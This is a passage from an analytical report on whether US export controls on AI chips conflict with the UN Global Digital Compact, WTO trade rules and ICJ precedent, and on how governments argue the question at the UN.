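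UN members have split when the General Assembly has dealt directly with export controls. In 2021 China proposed a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology that expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, and it passed with fewer than half of the UN's members in favour. The resolution is closer to the subject of chip controls than anything in the Compact, but it lacks the Compact's broad support.

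Governments returned to the question in December 2025, at a review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that began in 2003. The UN General Assembly adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) without a vote. In it, governments again called on states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that are not in line with international law, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. A UN draft from four days before adoption also called an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for digital development" a requirement for bringing developing countries fully into global value chains. Unlike 21(a), that passage did not single out small firms.

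In the speeches at the adoption, transcribed by machine in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), countries disagreed about how the compact should treat unilateral measures. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called the references to them "diluted" because they did not reflect the damage to developing countries' access to technology. Iran wanted a mechanism to deal with the measures and complained of "technological denial". Ukraine recorded a reservation on paragraph 52, the paragraph that mentions the measures, and defended restrictive measures as a legitimate foreign policy tool if they comply with international law.

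The United States defended economic sanctions as lawful and effective, and dissociated itself from any language to the contrary. This position is the clearest explanation of why a stronger clause would have been hard to get into the Compact, although a different administration negotiated the Compact in 2024. The American delegate also distanced the country from the Compact by opposing the outcome document's references to it. The United States, which runs the chip controls, had joined the consensus on the Compact fifteen months earlier.

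### Follow-up and review

The Compact has no procedure for complaints. A country that believes an export control on chips conflicts with paragraph 21(a) can say so in the General Assembly, but the Compact gives no one the authority to decide whether the country is right.

The first draft of the Compact provided for more frequent reporting and review than the adopted text. It invited states to report every year on what they had done, and planned a high-level review every two years. The May draft moved the reporting into the voluntary reviews that countries already prepare on their development goals, and planned only one high-level review. The adopted text drops the invitation to states to report. It asks the Secretary-General to map what the UN and others are doing to carry out the Compact, and to report on progress before a single review meeting.

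That meeting is due in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. During the current session, the Assembly's president is to appoint two facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead talks on how the meeting will work. At the WSIS review, governments also asked UN agencies for a joint plan to combine the follow-up to WSIS and the Compact, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency. The 2027 meeting will be the first formal review of the Compact since the United States opposed references to it. The Group of 77 could use it to ask again for the clause on unilateral measures that it did not get in 2024.

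## Could a chip control breach any of these texts?

A chip control can contradict the Global Digital Compact, but that would not break the law, because the Compact is not legally binding. The binding rules that a control might break are in trade treaties, which usually contain an exception for national security.

### The legal force of a General Assembly resolution

Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states. Articles 11 to 14 apply this power to particular subjects, among them disarmament, economic cooperation and the development of international law. They also bar the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks, though the Assembly may still discuss it. The Assembly can bind states on a few internal matters, such as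 what each pays towards the UN budget, but it cannot oblige a state to grant an export licence.

A resolution can still help prove that a legal rule exists. Customary international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it (a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*). The UN's main court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1996), wrote in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that Assembly resolutions "may sometimes have normative value" as evidence of a rule or of this belief. Whether a resolution does depends on its content, how the Assembly adopted it and whether states regard it as stating a rule. Some states had argued that a series of resolutions since 1961 proved a customary ban on nuclear weapons. The Court disagreed, partly because many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained.

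Ten years earlier, in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ (1986) had used a 1970 Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states as evidence of the customary rules against using force and intervening in another country's affairs. Governments had worded the declaration as a set of duties, and the United States had actively helped produce it.

The Compact resembles that declaration only in having been adopted by consensus. Governments that write that they "will promote" affordable compute are not describing a duty they already have. Their practice also suggests they have no such duty, since many of them require licences to export sensitive technology. China itself began requiring licences in April 2025 to export seven rare earth metals to any country, citing national security. The United States has also tried to weaken later references to the Compact. In October 2025 it proposed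 edits to a draft of the WSIS review text, which UN DESA, the UN's department of economic and social affairs, posted online. The edits appear to change "Reaffirming" before the Compact's name to "Recalling", which in UN drafting only notes that a text exists.

In its report, the UN Advisory Body counted 29 documents on AI in particular fields from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding. It also counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, although states would have to work out what they mean for AI. A legal limit on chip controls is therefore more likely to be in an older treaty than in a text about AI. The people the body consulted thought governments would need to agree treaty obligations before anyone could monitor or enforce AI rules.

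In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ also refused to treat a political promise as law. In 1979 Nicaragua's incoming government told the Organization of American States that it planned to hold free elections, and the US Congress later accused it of breaking "solemn commitments". The Court called the promise "an essentially political pledge" and found no instrument with legal force behind it. If another country accused the United States of breaking the Compact, it could use the same reasoning in its defence.

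### Three refusals compared with the Compact

People can still accuse a government of breaking a political commitment if the wording is precise enough to show what would break it. The Compact's clauses give different results for three kinds of refusal.

Suppose first that the United States refuses a licence to a Chinese cloud company. The promise to promote affordable compute in developing countries covers China if it counts as a developing country, as it does for UNCTAD. But governments did not promise to promote it in every country, or by selling chips. Principle 8(f), on reducing concentrations of technological capacity, does not clearly help China either, because much of the world's capacity is already there. The United States can argue that the Compact excludes military matters, which is a strong defence if the company works for the Chinese army but a weaker one if it runs shopping websites.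 China's best clause is 21(a), on a non-discriminatory digital environment that lets smaller firms compete. The licence requirement depends on where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters, so it also applies to a small Chinese firm with no military customers. The United States can answer that it examines applications individually, at least for H200-class chips.

The Diffusion Rule's caps would have been harder to defend if the United States had enforced them. They covered civilian buyers in countries such as India and Switzerland, which Washington did not consider adversaries, so the military exclusion would have done little to justify them. The caps would also have worked against principle 8(f) by keeping the largest clusters among American partners.

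However, the caps would have allowed the modest computing centres that the UN's experts had in mind. A single buyer could have imported about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence. At roughly $30,000 each, these would cost about $50 million, more than any vulnerable country would get from an equal share of the proposed UN fund. The caps would have hindered a government that wanted to train models close to the frontier, but the Compact includes no promise to help with that.

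In the third case, which is hypothetical, a UN-backed fund pays for a small computing centre at a university in Sudan or Afghanistan, and the United States refuses a licence for the chips. This would be the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with the Compact, in which governments wrote that they "will leverage" UN mechanisms to build high-performance computing capacity in developing countries. The usual defences would also be weaker, because the buyer and seller have agreed terms, the centre is civilian, and its cluster is too small to train a frontier model. The Diffusion Rule conflicted with a broad aim that the United States could say it was pursuing by other means, whereas this refusal would block a specific project of the kind UN members had asked for.

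Even this refusal might not be a breach. Sudan is at war, and an armed group could seize the chips. If the United States gave that reason and offered the university computing time in Kenya instead, it would still be promoting affordable compute. If it refused because Sudan is on a list, and offered nothing else, it would be hard to argue that it was promoting affordable compute.

The case hardest to reconcile with the Compact would thus involve very few chips. The controls on China, which matter most to the AI industry, are easier to reconcile with the text.

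### The ban on export restrictions

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States and China. Under Article XI, members may tax exports but may not restrict them through "quotas, import or export licences or other measures". A licence that officials are free to refuse is a restriction in this sense. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had broken Article XI by holding up export licences for semiconductors, sometimes for up to three months. Japan was trying to stop its companies from selling chips too cheaply, as it had agreed with the United States.

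American chip controls therefore probably conflict with Article XI, unless an exception covers them. They may also conflict with Article I, which requires a member to treat all other members the same in its export rules. Sorting countries into groups is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Renting out computing power is a service, so the November 2026 rule on remote access comes partly under a separate WTO agreement, in which a state's duties depend on which service markets it has agreed to open.

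The exception that matters is Article XXI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. Two of these are relevant to chips:

- The action concerns trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

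The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole question to the state concerned. Other governments once largely accepted this. In 1949 GATT members voted 17 to 1 to reject Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licences. But in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, a WTO panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. A state may largely decide what its security interests are, but it must do so in good faith, and its measure must be plausibly connected to them. Russia won because the panel found an emergency. The United States lost in 2022, when panels found no emergency serious enough to justify its steel and aluminium tariffs or its labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong.

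The military-supply clause is a better defence for the controls on China, because the United States has said from the start that Chinese weapons programmes use such chips. Panels have rarely had to decide how broadly to read "indirectly" in the clause. Restricting sales to every Chinese buyer is a broad way to keep chips from an army, but the connection is at least plausible. It would have been much less plausible for Swiss or Mexican buyers under the Diffusion Rule, where Washington would have had to rely on the risk of resale. The aim of keeping American companies ahead is the hardest to defend under Article XXI, unless a panel accepted that a technological lead is itself an essential security interest.

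### China's case at the WTO

On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations with the United States over the chip controls, alleging that they violated core WTO rules (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). China's commerce ministry said the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

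Consultations are only the first step in a WTO dispute. If they fail, the complaining country can normally ask for a panel after 60 days. Almost four years later, there is no sign that China has done so in this case, DS615. The Office of the US Trade Representative still lists it among the disputes against the United States.

Winning would bring China little, because the losing side can deprive the ruling of legal effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked appointments to it. The dispute over Hong Kong labels has been stalled for this reason, as Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) explained. China may also be reluctant to pursue the case because a strict reading of Article XXI could later be used against its own controls on rare earths.

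A smaller country would face the same obstacle, though some could also invoke other treaties. Singapore, one of the five countries the United States named in November 2026, has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004. The agreement repeats the ban on export restrictions, but its security exception is broader than the GATT's and, like the GATT's, depends on what the state "considers necessary".

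### No general duty to trade

Without a treaty, a country that cannot buy chips has very little legal basis for a complaint. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that a state need not continue trade relations "longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a complete trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these measures together amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs. The Court disagreed, although it found that American support for the armed rebels was unlawful intervention.

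If customary law permits an embargo on all trade, it is hard to see how it could forbid a licence requirement for one kind of chip. The judges did not treat the embargo as intervention, even though they had before them the 1970 resolution on friendly relations, in which governments declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. The US controls are also mostly meant to deny a capability rather than to extract a concession.

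Nicaragua nonetheless won its case against the embargo because it had a treaty with the United States. In that 1956 treaty, the two countries promised each other freedom of commerce and navigation, and either could end the treaty only with a year's notice. The United States gave notice and imposed the embargo on the same day. The ICJ found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo broke the treaty. It also found that the cut in the sugar quota did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, so even a country with a similar treaty might find it hard to challenge a restriction on a single product.

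The judges in that case rejected the American security defence. The 1956 treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, without the GATT's words "it considers", so the judges decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary. They found no evidence that Nicaragua, whose policies had not changed for four years, had become a threat in May 1985. Under the GATT, a state would have more freedom to judge whether a chip control was necessary.

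### What governments argue at the UN

China has put its case to the UN mostly in terms of rights and sovereignty. On 24 November 2026, five days after the latest American rules took effect, its ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that all countries had legitimate rights to use technology for peaceful purposes, and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In Geneva in July, another Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, said countries should be free to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to China.org.cn's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). That month China also called for equal AI sovereignty in a position paper to a UN meeting on digital security,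 according to Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

Neither ambassador is quoted as mentioning chips or the United States, but the complaint about barriers could easily apply to export controls. It also has some basis in the UN texts, in which governments endorsed wider access and a non-discriminatory environment. The Group of 77 has added a development argument, saying that unilateral measures cut its members off from technology. But it objects mainly to sanctions in general, and a country such as Kenya, which can buy chips without an American licence, has less to complain about than Iran.

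The United States can reply to China that a right to use technology peacefully is not a right to buy it from a particular seller. China relies on the same distinction when it requires licences for its own exports. The United States can also say that China does not separate civilian from military technology clearly enough for an exporter to know where a chip will end up. These replies do not address the point about taking sides, which may matter more to other developing countries. Many of them want both American chips and Chinese investment, and the controls can make them choose.

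American officials have defended the controls on security grounds since 2022, and more recently they have also rejected the UN's authority over the subject. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, dismissed the idea of global AI governance at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he offered "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning that countries should contribute to breakthroughs through partnerships rather than try to build every part of the technology themselves. In 2025 the United States had voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. The US said the text risked leading to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

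There is a serious argument behind this. The UN cannot check where chips go, and a rule requiring exporters to serve every country equally would also require them to serve governments that misuse the chips. But Helberg also said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", and a Malaysian company waiting for an export licence could make the same objection to the licence requirement. Security does not fully explain why a qualifying American company in Malaysia is exempt from that requirement. The US government can say that companies based in the United States are easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

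Critics can also argue that ignoring a non-binding promise has consequences for a government. The United States wanted the UN texts of 2024. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, praised the American-sponsored resolution on AI as a path to cooperation that would "promote equitable access". Other governments can quote such statements whenever the United States refuses a licence or asks for their support on something else.

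Departing from the Compact may have few consequences. Its clearest promise on AI was to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* recounts that the Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side (AP, 2026). That vote was a plainer departure from the Compact than any of the chip controls, and its main consequence was an embarrassing defeat at the UN.

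The United States withdrew the Diffusion Rule partly to limit the diplomatic damage from foreign governments' displeasure, but the administration did not mention the Compact.
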